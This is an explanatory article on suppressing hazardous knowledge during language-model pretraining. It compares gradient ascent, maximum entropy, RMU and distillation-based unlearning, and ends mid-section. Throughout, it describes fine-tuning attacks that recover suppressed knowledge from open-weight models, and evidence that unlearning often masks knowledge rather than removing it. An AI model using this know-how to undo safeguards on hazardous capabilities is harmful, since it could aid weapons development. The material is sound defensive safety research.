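# Unlearning during pretraining: can a language model be trained against unwanted knowledge from the start, and what does it cost?

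## What does it mean to unlearn something while a model is still being pretrained?

Machine unlearning is the practice of removing particular knowledge, or the influence of particular data, from a machine-learning model without retraining it from scratch. One use is privacy, since a person may have the right to withdraw their records from a system that has already learned from them. Researchers who work on large language models often use the term more broadly, to mean making a model bad at a whole subject, such as the engineering of pathogens, while preserving its other abilities. Unlearning is usually done after the model has been trained, which is called post-hoc unlearning. A few researchers have tried moving it into pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, so that the model is trained against learning one subject while it is still learning all the others.

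If training works against the unwanted knowledge from the first step, the model has nothing to unlearn yet, so "suppression during pretraining" is probably a better description than "unlearning". *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), the most direct test of the idea so far, also describes it as suppression.

### How pretraining puts knowledge into a model

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, though here every word can be treated as one token. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Vocabularies contain tens of thousands of tokens, and 32,000 is a typical size. Pretraining consists almost entirely of practicing this prediction. The training program shows the model real text, compares its prediction with the token that actually follows, adjusts the model slightly, and repeats this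 over billions of tokens.

Suppose a half-trained model is reading the sentence "The antidote to a heparin overdose is protamine." The drug heparin stops blood from clotting, and protamine binds to it and cancels the effect. After "is", the model gives "protamine" a probability of 0.02. The standard measure of its error is the cross-entropy loss, which for a single token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. Here the loss is 3.9 nats (a nat is the counterpart of the bit for natural logarithms). At p = 0.5 the loss would be 0.7 nats, and at p = 1 it would be zero. In the words of *Words as Difference Makers* (2026), "the higher the predicted probability for the actual token, the smaller the loss." When researchers quote a loss for a model, they mean the average over all the tokens in some body of text.

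A model's predictions depend on its parameters, also called weights, which are millions or billions of numbers inside the network. For each batch of text, the training program computes the gradient, which shows whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. It then moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. One update might raise the probability of "protamine" from 0.020 to 0.021. After enough passages about heparin, the model completes the sentence reliably. It learns the fact through many small changes spread across parameters that it also uses for grammar, chemistry and everything else it can do, and most of the difficulty of unlearning comes from that sharing.

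Fine-tuning is further training of a model after its pretraining ends. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), a tutorial, describes supervised fine-tuning as mechanically "no different from pre-training", except that the dataset is much smaller and more carefully chosen. Developers use it to turn a raw model into an assistant, but anyone else with the weights can use it to teach the model whatever they like.

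### Four things to do with a flagged passage

Suppose that a developer wants the model not to know medicine, which is then called the target domain. Researchers use medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge because small models can learn a measurable amount of it and because it is closely related to biology, which the model should still learn. Rathi and Radford (2026), whose set-up Glarou and Jaggi adopt, say in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that they could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous capabilities. A classifier, a much smaller program that scores text by subject, goes through the training corpus and flags what looks medical, including the sentence about protamine. The developer then has to decide what the training program should do when it reaches that sentence.

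The model can learn from the sentence as it would from any other. This is ordinary pretraining, and it produces the unfiltered model, which is the baseline for everything else.

The developer can filter out the sentence, most simply by dropping the whole document. Rathi and Radford also filter single tokens, either by letting the model read "heparin" and "protamine" as context without computing a gradient from them, or by replacing the words with a blank placeholder. In every version, no loss is computed on the flagged text, so the probability of "protamine" depends on the rest of the corpus. The model may well still learn about the drug, since a biology text that the classifier missed could mention it, and filtering provides no signal to oppose what the model learns there.

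A third possibility is to train against the sentence. The program computes the same gradient as before but steps in the opposite direction, which raises the loss on the sentence and lowers the probability of "protamine" from 0.02 to 0.01 and on towards zero. This reversed step is called gradient ascent. On its own it would wreck the model, because the sentence also contains ordinary English such as "antidote to" and "overdose is", and the step makes those phrases less likely too. Gradient difference therefore combines the ascent with ordinary loss minimisation on text the model should learn, which keeps repairing the damage. The objective doesn't specify what should replace "protamine" or limit how far its probability can fall. At a probability of 0.0001 the loss is 9.2 nats, and another step can push it higher.

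The program can instead train the model to be as unsure as possible. The maximum entropy objective pushes the prediction towards the uniform distribution, in which each of the 32,000 tokens has a probability of about 0.00003. If this fully succeeds, "protamine" is exactly as likely as "umbrella" after "The antidote to a heparin overdose is". The objective has a definite stopping point, at a loss of ln 32,000, or 10.4 nats. If the model already gave "protamine" less than an equal share, the objective would raise its probability, whereas gradient ascent would keep lowering it.

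*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) describes gradient difference and maximum entropy as they are used in the post-hoc literature, which also supplies the vocabulary. The forget set is the collection of target-domain documents to which the unlearning objective is applied, and the retained data are examples that the model should continue to handle well. In post-hoc work both are usually separate, curated collections, and the survey *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that the forget set need not come from the model's training corpus. The arrangement is simpler during pretraining, because the retained data are the text from which the model is already learning, and the forget set can come from the documents that the filter removed.

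Filtering out a passage and training against it are therefore compatible, and Glarou and Jaggi do both. They remove the documents that their classifier rates most medical, up to a fifth of the corpus by tokens, but use only the top twentieth as the forget set, because a mistake there does more harm. If the classifier wrongly flags an essay on gardening, the model loses one essay through filtering, whereas suppression would train it against gardening.

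### Why a developer would want this

The worry is about knowledge that would help somebody build a biological or chemical weapon or carry out a serious cyberattack. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment of general-purpose AI, several developers added safeguards to recent models before release because they could not confidently rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can add safeguards by screening the questions and answers, and it can change the model when something goes wrong.

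Once a model's weights are released, anyone who downloads them can switch off the filters around the model and fine-tune the model itself, and the developer cannot recall the copies. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) calls this freedom to modify the model the defining challenge of open-weight safety, and notes that fine-tuning undoes existing protections within several hundred steps or fewer. The problem affects capable models as well as weak ones. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

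Ignorance is appealing as a safeguard because someone who downloads the model cannot simply switch it off. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes careful filtering of training data as currently the hardest safeguard to remove after release, and lists reliable unlearning of dangerous capabilities among its research priorities. Suppression during pretraining builds on filtering, in the hope that training against unwanted text might work better than leaving it out. A determined attacker with enough medical text can still teach medicine to any model that is able to learn, and Glarou and Jaggi say the goal is to make this harder. Ignorance also doesn't stop a model from using knowledge that a user supplies in the prompt, as O'Brien and colleagues found with their filtered models.

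### Two kinds of slower learning

"Does it make the model learn more slowly?" is an ambiguous question here, and the two readings call for opposite answers.

Unlearning could slow a model's learning at two stages. During pretraining, suppression steps change parameters that the model also needs for subjects such as history and arithmetic, so it may learn the retained data more slowly, which is a drawback for the developer. After release, slower learning is the goal, because it hinders an attacker who fine-tunes the model on the target domain.

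If suppression has damaged a model generally, the model may learn medicine slowly because it learns everything slowly. A single score on medical text can make this damage hard to distinguish from targeted unlearning. A claim that a model resists medical fine-tuning therefore means little unless we also know how the same model performs on retained text.

Rathi and Radford use a further measure, "compute slowdown", that is easy to confuse with both. It compares a model's training with the amount of pretraining an ordinary, unfiltered model would have needed to reach the same loss. Suppose an ordinary model passes 3.02 nats on general text nine-tenths of the way through its training, and a suppressed model ends its full training at 3.02. Suppression has then set the model back by a tenth of the training run. On medical text, the developer wants the slowdown to be large. The slowdown on either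 kind of text doesn't measure how much fine-tuning an attacker would have to do.

### What researchers measure

Three quantities carry most of the evidence.

General loss is the next-token loss on retained text that the researchers held out of training; higher is worse. Glarou and Jaggi measure it on documents that passed their medical filter and report each model's loss as a difference from the unfiltered model's. A general loss of +0.02 means the loss is 0.02 nats per token higher, so the model typically gives the right token about 2 per cent less probability than the unfiltered model does. The difference can be slightly negative, presumably because a model that skips medical text trains on more of everything else in the same number of steps. The difference doesn't show whether a gap is lasting damage or a delay that more training would close.

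An average over web text may hide the loss of a particular ability, so researchers also test their models on benchmark questions. Small models answer these with near-chance accuracy, and Rathi and Radford found that even the ordinary models among their smaller ones were too weak for accuracy to give any signal. Researchers can instead measure task loss. They show the model a question without answer options and compute the loss on the text of the correct answer, averaged over its tokens. Suppose the question is what reverses a heparin overdose, and one model gives "protamine" a probability of 0.001 while another gives it 0.03. Both would probably answer wrongly, so accuracy would rate them equal, but their task losses of 6.9 and 3.5 nats show that the second is much closer to producing the right answer. The developer wants task loss to be high on medical questions and low on biology questions.

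Recovery cost measures resistance as the number of target-domain tokens an attacker must fine-tune a model on to bring its target-domain loss down to the unfiltered model's. Glarou and Jaggi fine-tune on articles from PubMed, the database of biomedical literature, and test on other PubMed articles. They try a range of learning rates (the size of each update) and use the fastest recovery, because a poorly tuned attack would make the defence look stronger than it is. They also divide each recovery cost by that of a model trained with filtering alone, to see what suppression adds.

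The following invented numbers show how to use a fine-tuning curve to measure how much fine-tuning the other models need to match the unfiltered model. The unfiltered model has a loss of 3.00 nats on held-out medical text, so the other models have to reach that loss.

| Medical fine-tuning tokens | Filtering only | Suppressed model A | Suppressed model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.30 | 9.00 | 4.00 |
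| 100,000 | 3.10 | 3.20 | 3.70 |
| 200,000 | **3.00** | 3.05 | 3.50 |
| 300,000 | 2.96 | **3.00** | 3.38 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.90 | 2.91 | **3.00** |

The filtered model reaches that point after 200,000 tokens, model A after 300,000 and model B after a million. Recovery therefore takes 1.5 times as many tokens for model A as for the filtered model, and 5 times as many for model B. But a million tokens is only about 750,000 words, or several books, so a fivefold increase can still leave the amount of training text small.

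Before any fine-tuning, model A appears to retain far less knowledge than B, the other suppressed model. Its loss of 9.00 is close to random guessing. But most of that apparent deficit disappears as soon as fine-tuning begins, and A returns to the line on less than a third of the text that B needs. A high loss on the target domain shows that the model's outputs are bad, but it does not by itself prove that the knowledge is absent. The network may still contain most of what it needs to get from "heparin" to "protamine", with a small adjustment on top that spoils the final prediction and that a little fine-tuning can remove.

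An extremely high loss on medical text is a reason to suspect that the model still knows something about medicine. A model that had never been trained on medical text would still predict the ordinary English in a medical article, so its loss would be raised but not enormous. To do worse than uniform guessing, a model has to predict wrong tokens with some confidence, and to do that only on medical text, it must at least recognise medical text. Matching the outputs of a model that never saw the unwanted material doesn't show that the knowledge is gone either. Lee and colleagues trained a model to imitate such outputs almost perfectly, and it still relearned the material much faster than the model it imitated.

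## Why apply the objective during pretraining rather than afterwards?

The case for applying the objective during pretraining rests on evidence that post-hoc unlearning leaves most of the unwanted knowledge in the network. Post-hoc unlearning is more convenient, because it takes a finished model and perhaps a few hundred updates. If the first attempt ruins the model, the developer can discard that copy and try other settings on the original. When the objective is applied during pretraining, a bad choice of settings can spoil the whole run, and pretraining is the expensive part of building a language model.

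### How RMU works

The post-hoc method researchers most often use for comparison is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced in 2024. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) still lists it among the most widely used unlearning methods. Gradient difference and maximum entropy act on the model's predictions, whereas RMU acts on the model's internal state before it makes a prediction.

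A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, called an activation vector, and passes it to the next layer. The last layer's numbers determine the probabilities. Somewhere in the middle, the activations for "The antidote to a heparin overdose is" have to carry enough information about heparin for the later layers to arrive at "protamine". RMU picks one such layer and trains the model on a loss with two terms, which *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) writes out in full. With slightly different letters, it is:

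L = ‖h(x_F) − s·u‖² + β·‖h(x_R) − h₀(x_R)‖²

Here h(x) is the model's activation vector at the chosen layer for a text x, where x_F comes from the forget set and x_R from the retained data. The vector u is a fixed, random unit vector, and s scales it to give the target. The activations h₀ come from a frozen copy of the original model, and β sets the weight of the second term. The first term is small when all medical text produces the same meaningless vector, and the second is small when all other text produces the same activations as in the original model. Later variants mostly change the target. For example, *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes Adaptive RMU, which scales the random vector to the size of the original activations.

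If the training succeeds, a sentence about heparin and a sentence about insulin produce almost identical activations from the chosen layer onwards, so the later layers lack the information needed to predict "protamine". But the earlier layers must still distinguish medical text from other text, or the model could not make both terms small at once. Developers also usually update only some of the layers. In their English and Korean experiment, for instance, Lee and colleagues updated layers 5 to 11 of a 14-layer model and steered the activations at layer 11. After RMU, the layers above that point still contain whatever they contributed to the unwanted predictions, although they no longer receive useful input.

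### Why unlearning afterwards tends to hide knowledge

The problem is easy to see in RMU, but it probably affects post-hoc methods in general. *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, a personal account by a member of Lee's group, attributes the problem to how networks store what they learn. Because the same weights serve many subjects, removing medicine properly would require rebuilding much of the shared structure. Most unlearning methods change the weights too little to do that, so fine-tuning can recover the capability from the structure that remains. The author reports consistent empirical support for this explanation but no formal argument that it must be true.

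Running the unlearning for longer may not help much either. Once a piece of medical knowledge stops affecting the model's predictions, changing the weights that hold it doesn't change the loss, so the gradient no longer updates them. *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective [Progress Report]* offers a hypothesis of this kind to explain why it helps to re-elicit the unwanted capability during unlearning, which gives those weights a gradient again.

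### A model that imitates ignorance

One objection is that existing methods are just crude. They make a model produce noise, or something worse than noise, on medical text, which a model that had never studied medicine wouldn't do. A method that reproduced the behaviour of real ignorance might also remove the knowledge. Lee and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) tested the most favourable version of this idea.

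The researchers worked in two settings where they could separate the wanted and unwanted material perfectly. In the language setting, a model of about 100 million parameters should know English but not Korean. In the arithmetic setting, a model of about 300 million parameters should be able to add and subtract but not multiply or divide. The arithmetic problems were written both as equations and as short stories about marbles or cookies. For each setting, the researchers pretrained a reference model on everything and, to show what perfect filtering would produce, an "oracle" on the wanted material only.

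They then trained the reference model to imitate the oracle by distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce a teacher's full set of next-token probabilities instead of learning from the actual next token. The training text included both kinds of material, so the reference model learned to respond to Korean as a model that had never seen Korean would. As a control, they trained a second student from random weights to imitate the same oracle. Both students' outputs ended up almost indistinguishable from the oracle's.

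The researchers then attacked all three models by fine-tuning them on the missing material for 500 steps (about 8 million tokens of Korean or 2 million of arithmetic). They tried ten learning rates and used the attacker's best result at each point. The student that started as the reference model relearned the material quickly. The oracle and the student that started from random weights relearned it slowly, at about the same rate.

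The control rules out the outputs as the explanation. Both students gave the same answers before the attack, but only one started from weights that already encoded Korean. Starting without the knowledge only slowed the attack, though. According to one of the authors, even the oracle in the arithmetic setting, which was pretrained without multiplication or division, reached 50 per cent performance under the attack.

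### Unlearning first, then training a new model

If the problem lies in the inherited weights, one remedy is to train a new model without them. Lee and colleagues call the simplest version Unlearn-and-Distill. They apply an ordinary post-hoc method to the reference model, then use the result as a teacher for a student that starts from random weights. The student learns the behaviour the teacher displays, and the hope is that it doesn't acquire knowledge the teacher still has but no longer displays.

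They started from three unlearning methods, which behaved very differently in trial runs. Before unlearning, the language model had a loss of 4.94 nats on English and 3.47 on Korean. A hundred steps of gradient difference raised the Korean loss to between 31 and 35 nats, depending on the learning rate, and the English loss to about 5.0 or 5.1. Maximum entropy raised the Korean loss to between 11.3 and 12.4 nats and left the English loss between 4.94 and 4.99. The model used the tokenizer of Google's Gemma models, which has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so uniform guessing would give a loss of 12.5 nats. Maximum entropy naturally stops at that level, and it came close. RMU was less selective. At a learning rate where the other two methods raised the English loss by less than 0.1 nats, RMU raised it by 0.5, and it raised the Korean loss only to 7.3.

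In arithmetic, just ten updates with gradient difference or maximum entropy, at suitable learning rates, cut accuracy on multiplication and division from 87 per cent to under 2 per cent, while accuracy on addition and subtraction fell from 87.5 per cent to about 81. Ten updates seem very unlikely to have removed everything the model learned in a thousand steps of pretraining, and the relearning results suggest that they didn't.

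In both settings, the distilled students resisted relearning better than their unlearned teacher models, and some came close to a model trained with perfect filtering. The weak case was RMU in arithmetic, where the initial unlearning was poor. Enough of the ability remained in the teacher's predictions that the student relearned it quickly.

Training a new student from scratch takes a lot of compute, so the researchers also developed a compromise that takes less, UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs). After unlearning, they damage a copy of the model by shrinking its weights and mixing in random noise. They then repair the copy by distillation from the undamaged unlearned model, until it recovers 95 per cent of its teacher's performance on the retained data or has gone through the pretraining data once. A number α between 0 and 1 sets the amount of damage. At 0 the student would keep all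 the old weights, and near 1 it starts almost from scratch. More damage requires a longer repair but makes the model more resistant to relearning. In the language setting this trade-off was roughly linear, and even α = 0.2 brought a noticeable improvement. In arithmetic, worthwhile gains began at about 0.55.

Lee and colleagues report that UNDO, at its strongest setting, matched the resistance of a model retrained with perfect filtering, using 60 to 80 per cent of the compute and labels on only 0.01 per cent of the pretraining data. Closing only half the gap between ordinary unlearning and perfect filtering still took around 30 per cent of the compute for training from scratch, which one reader called "brutally expensive". One of the authors replied that the percentages weren't firm and that companies probably have better distillation techniques. A full distillation run in these experiments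 took about as much compute as retraining on filtered data, whereas the reader had expected about a tenth.

The researchers also tried UNDO on Gemma-2-2B, an existing model of about 2 billion parameters, using the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, a set of questions on hazardous subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. UNDO again slowed relearning, but performance on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, fell by 4.88 per cent on average. Other methods offered a similar trade-off in this test. The researchers suspect they stopped the repair too early, since they distilled on text equal to only 0.015 per cent of the original pretraining corpus, compared with 20 to 35 per cent in the smaller experiments.

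So the robust results all came from redoing a large part of the training. *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* concludes that efficient and robust post-hoc unlearning may be unattainable, and that what works is "never learning in the first place" or damaging the model enough to destroy the relevant structure. Rathi and Radford offer some further support, having found token filtering ten times as robust to fine-tuning as a state-of-the-art unlearning method. These findings are a reason to intervene before the knowledge forms, but they favour filtering as much as suppression. The suggestion that suppression might do better came from an argument about why distillation had worked.

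### The proposal under the post

Lee and colleagues announced their results on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, on 13 June 2025. A commenter whom the authors call Fabien questioned whether unlearning and then distilling was really different from filtering. He suspected that an RMU model amounts to the rule "noise if detect harmful else original". On that view, the unlearned model contains an implicit classifier, and during distillation it gives the student noise on passages it classifies as harmful and ordinary predictions on everything else. If so, a developer could get much the same result by training a small classifier, flagging the harmful text, and distilling from the untouched model on the remainder.

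There was one way in which the two might differ. A filtered student gets no signal at all from harmful text, while a student of the RMU model learns to produce noise on it. If learning to produce noise was what made the student robust, Fabien argued, a developer could train for it directly, without any teacher. He thought that "using unlearning techniques like GradDiff/MaxEnt during pretraining" might be very powerful. (GradDiff and MaxEnt are the usual abbreviations of gradient difference and maximum entropy.)

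Addie Foote, one of the paper's authors, asked him to elaborate, and he gave a formula for the gradient-difference version. If p is the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next, the loss on that token would be:

| | Harmful token | Any other token |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining | −ln p | −ln p |
| Filtering | 0 | −ln p |
| The proposal | +ln p | −ln p |

The last row is gradient difference applied token by token. On a harmful token, the loss falls as p falls, so training makes "protamine" less likely.

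One commenter had "a cached thought" that people had found that unlearning during pretraining disrupts a model's capabilities in general or makes learning harder, but had no reference to hand.

### What the authors answered

Foote mainly disagreed with the claim that filtering and then distilling would achieve the same result as unlearning and then distilling. In distillation, a student learns from the teacher's predictions, which can reveal an unwanted fact even on harmless text. Suppose a company has data centres in two places, Y and Z, and the developer doesn't want the student to learn about the one in Y. The developer filters out every sentence that mentions it, but keeps a harmless sentence that gives the location of a data centre as Z. When predicting the location in that sentence, the teacher gives a high probability to both Y and Z because it has learned about both data centres.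 The student learns to reproduce both probabilities, and so it learns about Y from a sentence that never mentions it.

A preliminary experiment on TinyStories, a collection of very simple children's stories, gave some evidence of this. The student still did well on the unwanted material after it was removed from the distillation text. The same procedure worked in the English and Korean setting, probably because a teacher rarely predicts Korean when reading an English sentence, whereas wanted and unwanted stories share nearly the same contexts.

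The data-centre case is a good argument against distilling from a teacher that still knows the fact, but it doesn't apply to ordinary pretraining, which has no teacher and takes the next token from the text itself. Foote considered unlearning followed by distillation comparable to filtering followed by pretraining, and the proposal was to modify the second approach.

Fabien doubted that the leak distinguished the methods even within distillation. He reasoned that if RMU had failed to detect that the sentence about Z was harmful, the RMU model would make almost the same predictions there as the original model, and so would also leak Y. He was only about 60 per cent confident in this and asked whether the group had tested it. The authors replied that they had run no experiments on it, and that the noise half of his rule was probably accurate but small differences in the predictions on harmless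 text were likely to matter.

A second author defended post-hoc unlearning because a developer can unlearn, look at how the model behaves, adjust, and commit to the compute-heavy distillation only when satisfied. With filtering, the developer sees the effects only after pretraining. Unlearning also needs far fewer labels. Fabien answered that a developer could use the same few labels to train a classifier, let it flag the whole corpus, and improve it with little compute before pretraining starts. He thought that checking the classifier would be about as informative as watching an unlearned model, because unlearning is shallow, and a model that gives no help with a bioweapon may still predict the relevant pretraining text perfectly well. That seems a fair answer for filtering but a weaker one for his own proposal, since a developer can use the classifier to see which passages the training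 will push against, but not how that will affect the rest of the model.

### Does training for noise add anything?

Neither side had tried the proposal, but an experiment could show whether training for a high loss on harmful tokens has any benefit beyond leaving them out.

Results from the distilled students weakly suggest that applying the objective during pretraining does no better than filtering. The students started from random weights and trained on the whole corpus, including the Korean text, under a teacher that produced noise on Korean. With a maximum-entropy teacher, this is close to applying maximum entropy during pretraining. The best of the students roughly matched perfect filtering, with no sign that the noise gave any extra benefit. But these experiments were a poor test of the noise, because the filter made no mistakes and there was hardly any stray Korean to counteract. A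 real medical filter would let some medical text through, and suppression might counteract what the model learns from it.

Applying the objective during pretraining might only hide the unwanted knowledge rather than prevent the model from learning it. A model trained for noise on medical text could still pick up some medicine from the retained data, and end up with both the knowledge and a mechanism that masks it, which is roughly the condition of an RMU model. A high loss on medical text at the end of pretraining wouldn't show whether the knowledge was absent or masked.

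One could test this directly by pretraining two models on the same retained text and varying only the loss on the flagged passages, setting it to zero for one model and reversing it for the other. Both would then get the same medical fine-tuning, and their general loss would show whether the reversed loss had harmed everything else. Glarou and Jaggi later made essentially this comparison, using periodic gradient ascent on whole documents, and found that the models trained with gradient ascent took considerably more fine-tuning than the filtered ones.

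## How do gradient difference and maximum entropy change what the model learns?

Reversing the loss on a flagged passage looks like a mere change of sign, but its effect depends on how confident the model already is, and maximum entropy behaves quite differently. The easiest place to compare the objectives is in the logits, the scores that the last layer computes for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logit z_v of a token v into a probability:

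p_v = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

Ordinary training, gradient ascent and maximum entropy all backpropagate from the logits to the weights in the same way. On a given token, they therefore differ only in the gradient with respect to the logits. Training subtracts the gradient, so a positive gradient lowers a token's logit and a negative one raises it.

### Deriving the gradients

Here p, without a subscript, is the probability of the observed token, the one that comes next in the text. By the softmax formula, ln p is the observed token's logit minus ln Σ_u exp(z_u), and the derivative of that last term with respect to z_v is p_v. So the ordinary loss, −ln p, has gradient p_v − y_v, where y_v is 1 for the observed token and 0 for every other token. If the observed token is "protamine" and the model gives it a probability of 0.02, the gradient on its logit is −0.98. An ordinary step raises that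 logit and lowers all the others in proportion to their probabilities.

Gradient ascent minimises ln p instead, so the gradient for each logit is y_v − p_v. The gradient for "Protamine" is now +0.98, so its logit falls, while the logits of all other tokens rise.

Unlikelihood loss, −ln(1 − p), also penalises the observed token. Its gradient is the ascent gradient multiplied by p/(1 − p), the odds that the model gives the observed token, so for any single prediction the two methods push the logits in the same direction and differ only in strength. For the observed token's logit, the unlikelihood gradient is p. *CE-U* (Yang, 2025) reaches the same gradient by setting the observed token's logit to minus infinity, rescaling the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, and training the model towards the resulting distribution.

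Maximum entropy comes in two versions because the KL divergence, the usual measure of distance between probability distributions, depends on the order of the two distributions. Let N be the vocabulary size, p_v the probability the model gives token v, z_v that token's logit, and H = −Σ_v p_v ln p_v the entropy of the prediction. Then KL(model‖uniform) equals ln N − H. A small rise in z_v increases p_v at the rate p_v(1 − p_v) and reduces every other p_u at the rate p_u·p_v, so the gradient with respect to z_v is p_v(ln p_v + H). Since −ln p_v measures how surprising token v would be and H is the average surprise, minimizing this divergence lowers the logits of tokens that are less surprising than average and raises the rest. The logits of improbable tokens change very little, because the gradient is proportional to p_v.

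Reversing the order gives KL(uniform‖model), which equals, up to a constant, the ordinary loss averaged over the whole vocabulary, with each token treated in turn as the right answer. Its gradient is therefore the average of the ordinary gradients. For the logit of token v, this is p_v − 1/N, where p_v is the model's probability for v and N is the vocabulary size.

Most of the work on language models uses KL(model‖uniform). *Get Confused Cautiously* (Zhang, Liu and Patras, August 2024) minimises Σ_v p_v ln p_v, which is the same objective without the constant. It compares this with a label-smoothing loss from earlier work, whose gradient is p_v − 1/N up to a scaling factor, so that loss corresponds to KL(uniform‖model). *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, October 2024) proposes KL(model‖uniform) under the name "maximizing entropy", and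 Glarou and Jaggi use the same form during pretraining.

### A vocabulary of four tokens

Suppose the vocabulary has only four tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, where the observed token has 0.7. Later the observed token has fallen to 0.01 and the other three have 0.33 each. The gradients on the observed token's logit are:

| Objective | Formula | Observed token at 0.70 | Observed token at 0.01 |
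|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | p − 1 | −0.30 | −0.99 |
| Gradient ascent | 1 − p | +0.30 | +0.99 |
| Unlikelihood | p | +0.70 | +0.01 |
| KL(model‖uniform) | p(ln p + H) | +0.41 | −0.03 |
| KL(uniform‖model) | p − 1/N | +0.45 | −0.24 |

When the token's probability is 0.70, all four suppressing objectives lower it, and ascent is the weakest. At 0.99 the ascent gradient would be only 0.01, so ascent starts slowly on the facts the model knows best. At 0.01 ascent pushes with almost full force, although the model has nearly stopped predicting the token. Unlikelihood has almost no effect at that point, and both forms of maximum entropy raise the token's probability towards its equal share of 0.25.

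The example exaggerates that last effect. In a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens an equal share is 0.00003, and the gradient of KL(uniform‖model) can never push a token's logit up by more than that. The two forms can also push the same token in opposite directions. Suppose "protamine" has a probability of 0.02 where the model's entropy is 3 nats. KL(uniform‖model) lowers its logit, because 0.02 is far above an equal share. KL(model‖uniform) raises it slightly (the gradient is −0.02), because at 3.9 nats "protamine" is more surprising than the average token there. In the short run, the usual form of maximum entropy can therefore make the right answer a little more likely while making the model's current top choices less likely.

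### A push that never fades

As Yang's own formula shows, the ascent gradient on the observed token's logit never exceeds 1. Several papers, including Yang's, nevertheless describe the ascent gradient as exploding when confidence is low, and *Get Confused Cautiously* bases its stability argument on a factor of 1/p that grows without limit as p falls. That factor belongs to the derivative with respect to the probability, and the softmax multiplies it by p(1 − p) to give the gradient on the logit. The trouble is that the logit gradient stays near 1 indefinitely. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) attributes the excessive damage mainly to ascent giving more and more weight to tokens that the model has already unlearned. One remedy it considers is to weight each token by the model's own confidence. If the weight is p, held fixed during the step, the push in the example becomes 0.21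 at a probability of 0.70 and 0.01 at a probability of 0.01.

A rough calculation, assuming training can move the observed token's logit freely, shows how much the fading matters. Under ascent with a fixed step size, once p is small, each step raises the loss by about the same amount, so the loss grows linearly for as long as training lasts. Under unlikelihood, the gradient on the logit is proportional to p, so each extra nat of loss makes it 2.7 times smaller. The next nat then takes 2.7 times as many steps, and the loss grows only logarithmically with the number of steps.

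Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, proved a result of this kind for logistic regression, a simple two-class classifier. Under ascent, the distance from the starting weights grows in proportion to the number of steps. Under the loss they propose instead, negative preference optimisation (NPO), it grows logarithmically. NPO multiplies the ascent gradient by a weight of

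2p^β / (p^β + p_ref^β)

where p is now the probability of the whole answer, p_ref is the probability that the original model gave it, and β controls how fast the weight fades. With β = 1 and a one-token answer that started at 0.7, the weight is 1 at the beginning and about 0.03 by the time the answer is down to 0.01. As β approaches zero, NPO turns back into plain ascent. Zhang and colleagues don't regard all divergence as a fault, since unlearning has to move the model away from where it was. Their objection is to the speed.

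Gradient difference keeps pushing down the probability of each token in the unwanted text, however low it gets. In Lee and colleagues' model, this could make predictions on Korean so much worse than random guessing that the actual next token typically got a probability of less than one in ten trillion. One simple fix, which Glarou and Jaggi call truncated gradient ascent, replaces ln p with the larger of ln p and −ln N, so the push on a token stops once its probability falls below 1/N, the level of random guessing.

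### Where the probability goes

Lowering one token's probability has to raise others. Ascent gives the fastest rise to tokens that were already likely, because the gradient on each of the other tokens is −p_v. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.5 to "protamine", 0.4 to "vitamin" (vitamin K is the antidote to a different anticoagulant), and 0.05 to each of two further tokens. An ascent step against "protamine" pushes "vitamin" up eight times as hard as either of those two. After enough steps, the model confidently gives the wrong antidote instead of becoming unsure.

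The main objection to gradient ascent in *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) is that the lost probability may move to another specific token, leaving the prediction as peaked as before. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, calls this the "squeezing effect" and warns that ascent and NPO can look successful on standard measures when they have redistributed probability without removing knowledge. Unlikelihood and NPO have the same problem, since on a single token they differ from ascent only in how strongly they push its probability down.

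Maximum entropy treats the runner-up differently. With the same four probabilities, the gradients of KL(model‖uniform) are +0.16 on "protamine", +0.04 on "vitamin" and −0.10 on each of the two unlikely tokens, so training lowers both leading candidates until no token leads. Yuan and colleagues wanted that definite end point. In principle an unlearned model should behave like one that never saw the forget set, but nobody can predict how a large language model would behave without it. They tested a stand-in, a model fine-tuned without the unwanted material, and a judging model classed 74 per cent of its answers about that material as hallucinations, meaning plausible inventions. An untrained model guesses at random, which gives a target that doesn't depend on the data.

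Uniform guessing is a drastic target because it trains away the model's grammar on medical text along with the pharmacology. Even somebody who knows no medicine expects a noun after "the". Some variants are narrower. Unilogit, whose forget loss Glarou and Jaggi also tried, gives the observed token a target probability of 1/N and keeps the other tokens in their existing proportions. Zhai and colleagues flatten only the logits of the leading candidates, by penalising their squared distance from a common value, reasoning that the thousands of unlikely tokens have almost no influence on what the model writes. Glarou and Jaggi also distilled towards a weaker predictor of medical text, such as an early checkpoint of the same model or a smaller model trained on the filtered corpus, so that the target keeps some grammar.

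### At the first step of pretraining

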